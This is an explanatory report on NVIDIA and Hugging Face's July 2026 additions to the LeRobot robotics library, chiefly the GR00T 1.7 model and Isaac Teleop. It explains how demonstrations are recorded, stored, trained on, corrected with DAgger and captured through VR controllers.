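# NVIDIA and Hugging Face's July 2026 robotics additions to LeRobot

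## What did NVIDIA and Hugging Face add to LeRobot?

In July 2026 Hugging Face and the chip company NVIDIA added two NVIDIA tools to LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source software library for teaching robots by example. GR00T 1.7 is a model that controls robots, and Isaac Teleop is a framework for recording human movements as robot data. The companies said a third tool would follow, Cosmos 3, which is a world model, a type of model that predicts how a scene will change, often as video. With LeRobot a person can record a robot doing a task under human control, train a model on the recordings, run the model on the robot and publish all of it for others to reuse. Hugging Face also runs the Hub, a website where people share AI models, datasets and applications.

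The new version dates from July 7, when Hugging Face published the post describing it, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026). The joint announcement on NVIDIA's blog came out at about the same time, and The Robot Report had covered the news by July 8 in *NVIDIA and Hugging Face bring new models and frameworks to LeRobot* (2026). NVIDIA has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, as Huang (2026) announced on September 3 in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. GR00T 1.7 is also no longer NVIDIA's newest robot model, since Docca (2026) introduced GR00T 2 on November 9 in *Practice Makes Precise*.

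### Teaching an arm to put a cup on a shelf

To get a small robot arm to move a cup from a table to a shelf, engineers traditionally describe the geometry of the arm and the contact between gripper and cup, and a planning program computes a path. In *LeRobot*, the Hugging Face team's paper on the library, Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) grant that this works in controlled settings, but argue that it takes a lot of expert effort and works poorly when the surroundings vary, as they do in a house. The library is for a different approach, in which the robot learns its behaviour from data.

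Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes the process in four steps: teleoperate, record, train, deploy. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly, often by moving a leader arm by hand while a follower arm copies it. A keyboard or phone also works. To put a cup on a shelf, for example, the person steers the arm to the cup, closes the gripper, lifts, and lets go over the shelf. LeRobot saves the camera video, joint positions and commands from that attempt as a demonstration, or episode. The person then puts the cup back on the table, a little to the left of where it was, and repeats the task.

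Training turns the demonstrations into a policy, the model that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. If the camera shows the cup to the left of the gripper, the policy should output joint commands that move the gripper left, because that is what the person did. This method is called imitation learning because training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the demonstrated actions. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries different actions and a reward tells it how well it did. With imitation learning, the user doesn't have to define a reward for placing the cup well, and the robot is less likely to damage the cup because it does less random exploring.

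Cadene and colleagues report good results from as few as 50 demonstrations with ACT, a small model popular among LeRobot users. But ACT learns one task at a time and needs retraining when conditions change.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a more flexible policy. It takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, so one policy can handle both "put the cup on the shelf" and "put the cup in the sink". GR00T 1.7 is a VLA, and it is fairly large for a robot model. NVIDIA says it has 3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Fifty cup demonstrations would be far too few to train it from scratch. NVIDIA did the first and largest round of training, on tens of thousands of hours of real and simulated data. The user downloads the result and trains it further on demonstrations from their own robot and task, which is called post-training or fine-tuning.

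Post-training matters partly because robots have different bodies. The SO-101, the low-cost open-source arm that many LeRobot users own, has a simple gripper, and Cadene and colleagues put the price of one arm's parts at about €225. A humanoid has two arms and perhaps fingers. Each is a different embodiment, with its own joints and sensors, so joint commands that place a cup with one would not work on the other. Hugging Face's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T in LeRobot* (2025) gives an example that post-trains an earlier GR00T for 20,000 steps on only 25 episodes, in which two small arms hand a cube from one to the other.

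These ideas existed before LeRobot, but according to Cadene and colleagues, researchers lacked a way to combine them. Control software tended to work with only one robot, datasets came in incompatible formats, and two implementations of the same algorithm could give noticeably different results. LeRobot addresses these problems with one library that provides a common dataset format, a common interface to the motors, and ready-made versions of the main learning methods.

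### What arrived in July, and what did not

In the announcement, NVIDIA argued that "costly and fragmented resources" still hold robotics back, and that shared models, data and workflows would help. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's cofounder and chief science officer, said GR00T 1.7 and Isaac Teleop were in LeRobot "today" and Cosmos 3 was "planned next". NVIDIA gave no date for Cosmos 3 beyond "soon". The announcement also lists NVIDIA resources that LeRobot users could already reach, which are easy to mistake for new ones.

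| Item | What it is | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T 1.7 | VLA for humanoid and other robots | Added; replaces GR00T N1.5 |
| Isaac Teleop | Framework for recording demonstrations with VR controllers and other devices | Added, as an example in LeRobot's source code |
| Cosmos 3 | World model for generating robot data and simulating scenarios | Planned, no date |
| Isaac Sim | Robot simulator | Already connected |
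| Isaac Lab | Framework for training robots in simulation, built on Isaac Sim | Already connected |
| Isaac Lab-Arena | Framework for testing policies in simulation | Already connected (January 2026) |
| NVIDIA's physical AI dataset | More than 350,000 real and simulated robot trajectories and 57 million grasps | Already connected |
| Jetson Thor with Reachy 2 | NVIDIA's on-robot computer, paired with an open-source humanoid | Already connected |

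GR00T 1.7, called GR00T N1.7 in code and model files, is the more complete of the two additions. Users can install it through LeRobot's normal installer and load NVIDIA's published model files directly. Hugging Face tested its version against NVIDIA's original code to check that the same inputs gave the same outputs. LeRobot went straight from N1.5 to N1.7, skipping NVIDIA's N1.6. Anyone who still needs N1.5 has to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1.

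LeRobot already had open VLAs from other developers, including Physical Intelligence's pi0 and Hugging Face's SmolVLA, when NVIDIA called GR00T 1.7 "the first open and commercially viable robot foundation model" in the announcement. A foundation model is a large, broadly trained model that others adapt. On its developer site, NVIDIA makes the narrower claim that GR00T 1.7 is the first open, commercially usable VLA "for generalized humanoid skills", which is easier to defend.

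The gap between the announcement and the software is wider for Isaac Teleop. NVIDIA described a framework that captures demonstrations from external devices and lets users expand and share the datasets, "all directly in LeRobot". Hugging Face's release post describes one set-up, in which a person steers an SO-101 with a virtual-reality controller. According to the installation guide in Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the example is not part of the standard LeRobot package, so users have to copy the source repository and install from there, and NVIDIA's own teleoperation package runs only on Linux. These limits are a modest hurdle for a robotics lab, but they may well stop a hobbyist with a Mac and a €225 arm from using the example.

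NVIDIA promised Cosmos 3 for LeRobot, but version 0.6.0 does not include it. The release does include three policies that learn to predict the future as part of their training (VLA-JEPA, FastWAM and LingBot-VA). GR00T 1.7 also has a component named Cosmos-Reason2-2B, but this is a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. It does not give LeRobot users the data generation and scenario simulation that NVIDIA promised from Cosmos 3.

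Most of version 0.6.0 came from outside NVIDIA. The release added or upgraded five VLAs, including GR00T 1.7. Another of the five, MolmoAct2 from the Allen Institute for AI, has a version that can run on an SO-101 without further training. Hugging Face also added six simulation benchmarks, two models that assess from video whether a robot has succeeded, and a tool that lets a person take over when a policy goes wrong and record the correction as new training data. The post mentions Isaac Teleop in a single bullet point near the end, under community news.

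### From Munich to version 0.6.0

NVIDIA and Hugging Face announced their partnership in November 2024 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Munich. In *Hugging Face and NVIDIA to Accelerate Open-Source AI Robotics Research and Development*, Vadrevu gave the difficulty of collecting data as the reason for the partnership. Developers of language models could use text from the internet, but robots need records of physical interaction, and collecting those across many tasks and places is slow manual work.

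The two companies planned to join their tools into one sequence. Users would collect demonstrations by teleoperation and in simulation with Isaac Lab, and store them in LeRobot's dataset format. NVIDIA's software would generate more data. Users would then train a policy by imitation learning, test it in simulation and run it on a real robot with an onboard NVIDIA Jetson computer. At the time, the companies had little to show beyond a picking demonstration, with LeRobot running on a small Jetson.

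The first GR00T model reached the library almost a year later. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.4.0* (2025), published on October 24, added GR00T N1.5, pi0 and pi0.5, as well as support for Reachy 2, a humanoid from Pollen Robotics. Hugging Face wrote that month that working with GR00T had previously meant using separate codebases, different dataset formats and custom hardware interfaces. One commenter on the release post, who had been trying to run GR00T N1.5 from NVIDIA's repository, called the change a "huge upgrade".

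In January 2026 the partners turned to testing and connected Isaac Lab-Arena to LeRobot's Environment Hub, which lets users share simulated environments and load them from within LeRobot. Palma and Choghari, in *Generalist Robot Policy Evaluation in Simulation with NVIDIA Isaac Lab-Arena and LeRobot*, show a policy attempting a task with a simulated microwave and a mustard bottle, and point to more than 250 ready-made tasks from the simulation company Lightwheel. In a press release of January 5, NVIDIA (2026) presented the new GR00T N1.6 and stated that "GR00T N models" were available in LeRobot, but the guide that Palma and Choghari linked to was still for N1.5. NVIDIA also wrote in January that Reachy 2 "will be" compatible with Jetson Thor, and by July it listed that pairing among the resources already connected.

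By July 2026, most of the 2024 plan existed in some form. Isaac Teleop extended NVIDIA's role to the first step, collecting demonstrations, and GR00T 1.7 updated the model in the middle of the sequence. Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA intended for cases where real data is scarce or too expensive to collect, was still missing.

### What each company stood to gain

The companies justify the partnership by its reach. In the July announcement, NVIDIA wrote that the partnership connects "NVIDIA's 3 million robotics developers with Hugging Face's 16 million AI builders". In January, the figures were 2 million and 13 million. In 2024, Vadrevu put Hugging Face's users at more than 5 million.

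These numbers are a poor guide to how many people work on robots with LeRobot. NVIDIA does not explain how it counts robotics developers, and the 16 million figure covers Hugging Face's whole community, not just LeRobot users. Cadene and colleagues report that a little over 2,200 people had shared datasets in LeRobot's format as of September 2025. That is a more direct measure, but it is a minimum because it leaves out anyone who only downloads or keeps their data private.

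NVIDIA's likely gain is that more people build on its models and then on its hardware. It gives GR00T away, but Hugging Face's 2025 guide listed an NVIDIA graphics processor as a requirement for training and evaluating the model, and Jetson Thor is also an NVIDIA product. LeRobot also brought NVIDIA users it might not otherwise reach. More than half of the datasets in LeRobot's format come from the SO-101 and its predecessor, the SO-100, and these datasets tend to be small. By the counts in Cadene and colleagues' paper, an SO-101 dataset holds about 15 episodes on average, against nearly 1,600 for the Franka Panda, an industrial-grade arm common in research labs. People who use the SO-100 and SO-101 have cheap arms and few demonstrations, so they benefit most from a model that somebody else has already trained.

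Hugging Face got a large model that it did not have to train, plus simulation tools and an on-robot computer for Reachy 2. More robotics work on the Hub could also bring in more paying customers. Version 0.6.0 lets users send a training job to Hugging Face's cloud by adding one option to the usual command, and the company bills them for the computing time.

Including GR00T in LeRobot makes it easy for users to try, but about as easy to replace with a rival that performs better on their task. Users can switch between GR00T, pi0.5, SmolVLA and MolmoAct2 while keeping the same datasets and tests. Hugging Face advertised this in 2025 as a reason to be excited about the integration.

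## How does LeRobot turn demonstrations into robot behaviour?

LeRobot users can swap one policy for another because every policy in the library trains on the same kind of dataset and runs through the same few commands. One such dataset, the public super_chatton, holds 100 episodes from an SO-101 arm with a front camera and a wrist camera. Its 73,842 frames, at 30 frames per second, come to about 41 minutes of demonstrations, or 25 seconds per episode. In *groot-n17-super-chatton*, Hub user nvkartik describes post-training GR00T 1.7 on this dataset inside LeRobot.

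Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet* lists most of the commands that take a user from a newly built arm to a working policy.

| Stage | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate | `lerobot-calibrate` | A file that matches motor readings to joint positions |
| Practise | `lerobot-teleoperate` | Live control of the arm, without recording |
| Record | `lerobot-record` | A dataset on the Hub |
| Annotate (optional) | `lerobot-annotate` | The same dataset with a description of each step |
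| Train | `lerobot-train` | A policy |
| Run | `lerobot-rollout` | A robot that acts on its own |
| Correct | `lerobot-rollout --strategy.type=dagger` | New episodes in which a person fixes the policy's mistakes |
| Retrain | `lerobot-train`, starting from the existing policy | An updated policy |

People who would rather not type commands can use LeLab, a browser interface released with version 0.6.0. It covers calibration, recording, training and running, but so far it supports only the SO-101.

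### Recording and storing the data

The user starts `lerobot-record` with the number of episodes and a sentence describing the task, such as "put the cup on the shelf". After each attempt, the user presses the right arrow key to save the episode or the left arrow key to delete it and try again. Deleting clumsy attempts keeps the policy from learning to imitate them.

In the dataset, the joint positions at each frame are the robot's state, and the person's commands are the action. On an SO-101, the state and the action are each six numbers, five for the joints and one for the gripper. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, the numbers go into Parquet files, a compact format for tables, and the camera images go into MP4 videos. Separate metadata files record what each column means, the frame rate, the task descriptions, and where each episode starts and ends. They also hold the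 average and range of each column, which the training program uses to put all the numbers on a similar scale. Since LeRobot 0.6.0, users with a depth camera can also store a distance for each pixel.

Without a common format, anyone who wants to train on another lab's data must first write a program to read it. Cadene and colleagues mention three earlier formats, including custom layouts that each worked for a single project. By September 2025, people had shared more than 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format. Some had converted their own data from robots that LeRobot could not control, such as the Franka Panda.

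Datasets in this format can still be incomplete, however. Cadene and colleagues counted 2,370 shared datasets, roughly one in seven, that do not name the robot. These are hard to reuse because the same six numbers can mean different things on different arms.

### Two versions of one format

Hugging Face introduced version 3.0 of the dataset format with LeRobot 0.4.0 in October 2025. In the previous version, 2.1, every episode had its own files, as Hugging Face's *Porting Large Datasets to LeRobot Dataset v3.0* shows. Super_chatton would need 100 tables and 200 videos in v2.1. In v3.0, many episodes share a file, and the metadata gives the position of each one, so large datasets open faster and users can stream them from the Hub during training without downloading them first. But programs written for v2.1 expect separate files for each episode, so they can't read v3.0 datasets.

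NVIDIA's GR00T code, which is separate from LeRobot, has this problem. *Fine-tune GR00T N1.7 for reBot Arm and Deploy on Jetson Thor*, a guide from the hardware company Seeed Studio, has users record data with LeRobot in v3.0 and then convert it to an older version, which the guide calls v2.0 in one place and v2.1 in another. LoongForge's *Quick Start*, for a different training framework, specifies v2.1. NVIDIA's *data preparation* guide requires an extra file, `modality.json`. In Seeed Studio's example, this file identifies the first six numbers as the arm and the seventh as the gripper.

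Converting the data is fiddly rather than difficult. The Korean model card *gr00t ffw sg2 finetune* describes a separate software environment with a different version of LeRobot, plus a tool for re-encoding the videos. It is also easy to lose information. One of Seeed Studio's scripts keeps only the state, action and task number from each row, so it drops any descriptions of individual steps. It also gives every task in the dataset the first instruction it finds. This is harmless if there is only one task, but if the robot puts the cup on the shelf in half the episodes and in the sink in the other half, all of them end up with the same instruction.

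Training GR00T inside LeRobot removes the conversion step for data recorded in v3.0. In Hugging Face's *GR00T N1.5 Policy*, a guide to the earlier model, the user passes the dataset's Hub name directly to `lerobot-train`. The GR00T 1.7 training run, which nvkartik calls "LeRobot-native", also used a LeRobot dataset and LeRobot's version of the model.

Anyone with an old v2.1 dataset still has to convert it to v3.0, and Hugging Face provides a script for this. Users may need the older format again if they later return to NVIDIA's code. Seeed Studio, for instance, converts its data a second time to prepare the trained model for TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running models faster, on a Jetson Thor. The format is still changing, and a diagram in Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline* already labels its input "LeRobot v3.1".

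### Describing each step automatically

A LeRobot dataset used to describe each episode in a single sentence. That may be enough for moving a cup, but making tea involves several steps, and a person might change the instructions halfway through. Version 0.6.0 added `lerobot-annotate`, which uses a vision-language model to describe what happens at each point in the video.

Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* uses the example of a 30-second tea-making episode. A model divides it into going to the counter, picking up the kettle, placing it on the burner and turning the burner on, with a start and end time for each step. It can also add a plan, a short memory of what the robot has done, and questions and answers about the scene. LeRobot stores these annotations in two optional columns. One holds text that stays true for a while, such as the current step, and the other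 holds events at a single frame, such as an interruption by the user.

To find the steps, LeRobot takes a frame every half second, prints the time on it, and arranges the frames in a grid. The model first describes only what it can see, then uses that description to divide the episode into steps. Hugging Face says a 30-second episode takes about 50 model calls in total, and the computing for 100 such episodes costs roughly $1.20.

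The results are still rough. Hugging Face tested the tool on 100 episodes that people had divided into 743 steps. The tool scored 0.197 for finding the same steps, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false steps. When it found a matching step, its description agreed with the human one 61% of the time. The score fell to 0.121 when both the step and its description had to match. Hugging Face describes this combined score as roughly 1.8 times an open baseline of 0.110, but it is only 1.1 times that baseline, while the 0.197 score is about 1.8 times.

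LeRobot checks the annotations before saving them, but it mainly checks their structure, such as whether each event falls on a real frame, so a well-formed description of something that never happened can pass. At this level of accuracy, the annotations are better used as a first draft for a person to correct than as finished training data.

### What training optimises

`lerobot-train` adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible. The basic objective of imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning, is to choose the policy's parameters θ to maximise

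Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the policy's input at time t: the camera images, the joint positions and, for a VLA, the instruction. The a's are the next H actions the person took, and p_θ is the probability the policy gives to those actions. The sum runs over every moment in the demonstrations.

The policy learns a probability distribution because people do the same task in different ways. If a bottle stands in front of the cup, some demonstrations will go around it to the left and others to the right. A policy that learned the average of the two would drive the gripper into the bottle. Modern policies therefore use generative models, which can represent both routes and pick one. Many of these, including GR00T, train on a more convenient substitute for the formula above, but the aim is still to produce actions like the demonstrated ones.

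The H actions form an action chunk. nvkartik used chunks of 16, which last about half a second at 30 frames per second, and set the robot to carry out all 16 before the policy predicts again. Chunks help large policies keep up with the robot. Cadene and colleagues measured 209 milliseconds per prediction for pi0 on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, while an arm at 30 frames per second needs a command every 33 milliseconds. But chunks also make the robot react late. If the cup slips just after a chunk begins, the arm carries on with the old plan until the chunk ends.

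For super_chatton, training ran for 20,000 steps of 64 examples each, or about 17 passes through the dataset. It took 5 hours and 49 minutes on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre processor. The training error, or loss, fell from 1.06 to 0.016, which means the policy's outputs came to match the recorded actions closely. Somebody still has to run the robot to measure how often it succeeds.

Version 0.6.0 made several parts of training faster or easier. In Hugging Face's own benchmark, the time to load selected episodes from a large dataset fell from 275 seconds to 0.06 seconds, which helps users who want to try an idea on a few episodes. The gain in training speed is smaller, and Hugging Face reports that training on video is up to about twice as fast. LeRobot can also now split a model across several graphics processors (GPUs) with a method called FSDP, so users can train models too large for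 one GPU. To train in Hugging Face's cloud, a user sets `--job.target` to the name of a rented machine. LeRobot uploads the dataset to a private repository if necessary and puts the finished policy on the Hub.

Three policies in the release are trained to predict the future as well as imitate demonstrations. VLA-JEPA and FastWAM make these predictions only during training. LingBot-VA also predicts video along with actions while the robot runs, then takes in the real camera images so that its predictions don't drift too far from what happened.

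### Running the policy

Before version 0.6.0, users ran a trained policy with `lerobot-record`, which Hugging Face now calls a hack. Version 0.6.0 introduced `lerobot-rollout` for this purpose. In its basic mode, it runs the policy for a set time, with the same cameras as in the recordings. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* describes other modes that record everything the robot does, or save the last 30 seconds when something interesting happens.

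By default, the robot waits while the policy calculates. With a large VLA, this makes the robot stop and start, so LeRobot also offers real-time chunking, in which the policy works out the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Cadene and colleagues tested a similar method with SmolVLA on an SO-100 arm. Average task time fell from 13.75 to 9.7 seconds, and the arm handled 3.8 cubes in one minute instead of 1.8. They describe the success rates as similar. The average fell only from 78% to 73%, but success at sorting cubes fell from 70% to 50%. The test was small, so that drop may be chance, or it may come from planning the next movement from slightly older images.

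### Why small errors grow

Suppose the policy steers the gripper a centimetre further right than the person did in any demonstration. The camera now shows a view that does not appear in the demonstrations, so the policy's next action is less reliable and may move the gripper further off course. Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, note that policies are prone to this when there are few demonstrations, as is usual for people with an SO-101.

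A policy's ability to recover from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each action. A 10-second task at 30 frames per second has 300 actions, so a policy that recovers immediately makes 0.3 bad actions per attempt on average. If the first mistake leaves the policy unable to recover, so that every later action is bad too, the average is about 41. Doubling the task to 20 seconds doubles the first average to 0.6 but more than triples the second, to about 149.

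Action chunks reduce the problem somewhat. With chunks of 16, the policy makes only 19 predictions in those 300 actions, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Recording more demonstrations of the same kind helps less than one might expect, because a skilled person rarely lets the gripper drift off course. Even hundreds of good demonstrations may contain few examples of how to bring it back.

### Taking over when the policy fails

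DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects the missing examples. Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection* traces it to a 2011 paper by Ross and colleagues, who proposed letting the policy act and asking an expert what to do in the situations it reaches. The expert's answers are added to the training data, so the policy learns from its own mistakes as well as from successful demonstrations.

The original method is awkward for a robot arm, because a person can't easily look at a picture and give the right angle for each joint. In human-gated DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the person watches the robot and takes control only when it is about to fail. LeRobot uses this version. With an SO-101, it works as follows:

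1. The user starts `lerobot-rollout` in DAgger mode and watches the policy try to put the cup on the shelf.
2. When the gripper is about to knock the cup over, the user presses the space bar. The robot stops, and the motors in the leader arm move it to the same position as the robot, so that the robot doesn't jerk when the person takes over.
3. The user presses Tab and guides the robot back to a position that it knows from the demonstrations. The user then picks up the cup properly.
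4. The user presses Tab again to end the correction and the space bar to let the policy continue.

A foot pedal can replace the keys, which leaves both hands free for the leader arm. By default, LeRobot saves only the corrections, each as its own episode, and marks every frame as a human intervention. The user can also save the policy's own actions.

The user then merges the corrections with the original demonstrations and runs `lerobot-train` again, starting from the existing policy. The user keeps the original demonstrations because a policy trained only on corrections might get worse at the parts of the task it could already do. The new policy will fail in other places, so the user repeats the process until the policy works well enough.

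In *Turning Failures into Training Data*, the robot maker ROBOTIS reports that adding 100 episodes with interventions to 150 ordinary ones raised the success rate from 62% to 93%, using its own software rather than LeRobot. ROBOTIS concludes that teaching recovery is far more efficient than collecting more successful runs. The results don't establish this, because the second policy also had 100 more episodes to learn from. A fair comparison would be with a policy trained on 250 ordinary demonstrations.

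### Judging success from video

After each round, the user needs to know whether the policy has improved. Watching every attempt takes time, so version 0.6.0 brought together four reward models, which estimate from recordings how well the robot is doing. Two of them, Robometer and TOPReward, are new to LeRobot and need no training on the user's own task. Robometer learned by comparing attempts in a collection of more than a million robot recordings. TOPReward gives an ordinary vision-language model the video and the instruction, then measures the probability the model gives to the word "True" as the answer to whether the robot did the task.

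Both can add a progress score to every frame of a dataset. If the score stops rising halfway through an episode, the robot probably got stuck there, and the user can look at that part of the video first. LeRobot can also use the scores in training to give more weight to the parts of a demonstration that made progress and less to hesitations or failed grasps. Errors in the reward model are then more serious. If it scores a cup balanced on the edge of the shelf as a success, the policy will learn to leave cups on the edge.

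## How does Isaac Teleop record human movements as robot data?

With Isaac Teleop, a person can record SO-101 demonstrations by moving a virtual-reality (VR) controller instead of a leader arm. The controller has no joint angles for the robot to copy, so the software has to calculate suitable angles from the controller's position many times a second.

### From the controller to the arm

Hugging Face's guide to the LeRobot version, *Isaac Teleop*, breaks the process into small steps. For example, a person reaching for a cup might move the controller 5 cm forward and 3 cm down.

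| Step | What happens | Result for this movement |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | CloudXR streams the controller's position, orientation and buttons to the computer | (0, −0.03, −0.05) m in the headset's coordinates |
| Coordinates | The software converts the movement to the robot's axes | (0.05, 0, −0.03) m |
| Clutch | It adds the movement to the gripper's starting position | Target of (0.25, 0, 0.12) m |
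| Limits | It checks that the target is in bounds and not too far from the last one | No change |
| Inverse kinematics | It calculates joint angles that put the gripper at the target | Five joint angles |
| Command | It sends the angles and the gripper opening to the motors | Six numbers |

CloudXR is NVIDIA's software for streaming between a headset and a computer. LeRobot's example starts it automatically, which takes about 30 seconds. In NVIDIA's quick-start guide, the user connects a Meta Quest or Pico headset by opening a web page in the headset's browser, typing in the computer's network address and clicking past a security warning. The user may also have to open ports in the computer's firewall. In simulation, CloudXR also sends pictures of the simulated scene to the headset, so NVIDIA's *Setting up Isaac Teleop with CloudXR* recommends a dedicated Wi-Fi 6 router and a top-end graphics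 card. With a real SO-101, the example reads only the controller's movements and buttons.

The coordinates need converting because headsets and robots label their axes differently. In OpenXR, the standard interface for VR devices, the second number is height and the third becomes more negative going forward. For the robot, the first number is forward and the third is height. The conversion also depends on which way the person was facing when the headset connected. According to NVIDIA's instructions for robots that run ROS, a widely used robot software system, the headset's coordinates stay fixed from that moment, so they advise the user to stand still and face the robot before connecting. If the user is turned to the side, pushing forward may move the arm sideways.

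### The clutch

The clutch is the grip button on the controller. The arm follows the hand only while the person squeezes this button past halfway. When the squeeze begins, the software stores two positions, the gripper's (home) and the controller's (p₀). From then on, with the controller at p, the target is

target = home + (p − p₀)

Suppose the gripper is at (0.20, 0.00, 0.15) m and the controller is at (0.45, −0.30, 0.60) m when the person squeezes. At that moment p equals p₀, so the target is the gripper's current position and the arm stays still. If the hand then moves by (0.05, 0.00, −0.03) m, the target becomes (0.25, 0.00, 0.12) m.

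Without the clutch, the controller's own position would be the target, so the arm would lunge towards a point 60 cm away as soon as the person took control, and might hit the cup. NVIDIA's *Retargeters* gives this jump as the reason for the clutch.

The clutch also lets the person cover more space than their arm can comfortably reach. They release the button, bring their hand back and squeeze again, as you would lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. At each squeeze, the software calculates the gripper's position from the measured joint angles, so the arm doesn't jump even if somebody bumped it during the pause. For the wrist's orientation, it keeps the last command instead of the measured value. The SO-101's wrist often falls short of the commanded orientation, and starting from the measured value would add that error to the command at every squeeze.

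The gripper moves in proportion to how far the person pulls the trigger. LeRobot scales the gripper's position from 0 (closed) to 100 (open), so a half-pulled trigger gives 50.

### From a target to joint angles

Before moving the arm, LeRobot keeps the target above the table and inside a loose box that extends a metre from the base in each horizontal direction. It also limits the target's movement to 10 cm per frame. At 30 frames per second, this still allows 3 metres per second, so it does little to slow the arm. According to Hugging Face, the limit mostly catches tracking glitches. If the target breaks a limit, the software adjusts it, prints a warning and continues, because a software crash mid-movement would leave the arm uncontrolled.

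Inverse kinematics then calculates joint angles that put the gripper at the target. LeRobot starts each calculation from the previous solution, which keeps the joints moving smoothly from frame to frame.

The SO-101 can't always match the hand's orientation because it has only five joints besides the gripper, and placing an object in space takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. The first joint turns the whole arm left or right, the next three move it within a vertical plane, and the last spins the gripper. The gripper can tilt up and down and spin, but it can't point to the left or right of that plane while staying in the same place. If the person turns the controller sideways to approach the cup's handle, there may be no set of joint angles that gives both the right position and the right direction.

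LeRobot resolves the conflict in favour of position by giving orientation a weight of only 0.01 in the calculation. The gripper goes to the right place, and the wrist follows the hand as far as it can. Users can change the weight, but a higher value makes the gripper's position less accurate and a lower one stops the wrist from following the hand. NVIDIA's version for a simulated SO-101 leaves orientation out of the calculation and sends the controller's roll straight to the joint that rotates the gripper. The same twist of the hand can therefore turn the wrist differently in the simulator and on the real arm.

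To save demonstrations, the user runs a script called `record.py`, which writes the joint commands to a dataset in LeRobot's format. A leader arm would give the same six numbers per frame, so a policy can train on recordings from both devices. But the dataset does not keep the path of the user's hand, so the session cannot be converted later for a robot with a different body. NVIDIA's simulator, Isaac Sim, can avoid this limitation. NVIDIA's *Teleoperation Synthetic Data Generation* describes two kinds of replay in Isaac Sim, which use either the recorded state of the simulated world or the person's original input.

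### How a leader arm differs

A leader arm needs neither a clutch nor inverse kinematics. If the person bends the leader's elbow to 40 degrees, the follower's elbow goes to 40 degrees. This also avoids the wrist problem, since an identical arm can copy any pose the person puts the leader in.

*U-ARM* (2025), a paper on low-cost leader arms, says these arms also help avoid singularities, which are poses, such as a fully stretched arm, where a small movement of the gripper can require a huge movement of the joints. With a VR controller, the operator can easily steer into one without noticing. According to *UniBiDex* (2026), working near singularities or where the robot might hit itself leads to commands that exceed the joint limits, slower recording and more failures. But the same paper says leader arms are bulky, restrict the operator's movements and need a redesign for each new robot.

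The redesign is no obstacle for SO-101 owners, because a matching leader arm already exists. Isaac Teleop supports this arm, which is the second of the two input devices in LeRobot's example. When a session starts, the follower moves gradually to the leader's position, and it holds still if the leader's signal drops out. But the user first has to build a plug-in from Isaac Teleop's source code. LeRobot's ordinary commands already work with the same leader arm over a serial connection, so someone whose only input device is a leader arm has little reason to use Isaac Teleop.

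### Hands and humanoids

VR tracking is more useful for robots with hands, where a matching leader is harder to build. Converting a person's movements into commands for a different body is called retargeting. A headset tracks 26 joints in each human hand. In NVIDIA's simulated tasks, the hands of the GR1-T2 humanoid take 11 commands each, and the Inspire hands on another humanoid, Unitree's G1, take 12. The software can't copy the joints directly, so it searches for robot joint angles that place the robot's fingertips in positions matching the person's.

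NVIDIA's *Retargeting Interface* includes an example that scales the hand's movements by 1.2 and smooths them over time. The user has to supply a file describing the robot hand's geometry, with reference points at the fingertips. If the points are halfway along the fingers, the calculation lines up the wrong parts of the hand and a pinch may not close.

The buttons on a VR controller are enough to control the G1's simpler three-fingered hand. The trigger closes the index finger, the grip button closes the middle finger, and both buttons move the thumb. The left thumbstick makes the robot walk, and the right one turns it and raises or lowers its hips. Each frame contains 32 numbers: 7 for the position and orientation of each hand, 7 for the finger joints of each hand, and 4 for walking. Their order must match the one the robot uses. NVIDIA warns that a mismatch causes "silent control errors".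 For example, a number meant for a finger could drive an arm without any error message.

NVIDIA's *Isaac Teleop* recommends controllers for picking and placing, because their position tracking is precise and a physical trigger suits a gripper. It recommends hand tracking or gloves when individual fingers matter. The wider framework supports these devices, but LeRobot's example can't use all of them:

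| Device | What it captures | In LeRobot's example (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest 2, 3 and 3S | Controllers, hands | Controllers only |
| Pico 4 Ultra | Controllers, hands, full body | Controllers only |
| Apple Vision Pro | Controllers, hands | Controllers only |
| Manus gloves | Detailed finger movements | No |
| Logitech rudder pedals | Foot movements, for walking or crouching | No |
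| OAK-D camera | Video for the recording | No |
| SO-101 leader arm | Joint angles | Yes |

The SO-101 leader was still a planned device in June 2026, when NVIDIA's *Ecosystem* listed it with other leader arms, the SpaceMouse (a desktop knob the user pushes and twists), gamepads and keyboards.

### Speed and data quality

The evidence on VR controllers is mixed. *KUKAloha* (2026) compared ways of controlling an industrial arm for construction work. Operators using VR or augmented reality succeeded in 35% of attempts and had collisions in 55%. With a plain leader arm, they succeeded in 60% and took 78 seconds on average. A teach pendant, the handheld control panel that comes with industrial robots, had the highest success rate (85%) and caused no collisions, but each attempt took 259 seconds. The paper's own method, a leader arm with automatic camera-based alignment, had an 80% success rate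 and took 44 seconds.

VR did better in *Static Is Not Enough* (2026), which compared a VR controller with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob, on stationary and moving tasks. People using VR succeeded more often, finished faster and reported a lower workload. The two studies are compatible, since a VR controller can be easier to use than a SpaceMouse but less precise than a leader arm. They also used different robots and VR software, and details such as a clutch or the handling of unreachable poses could change the results substantially.

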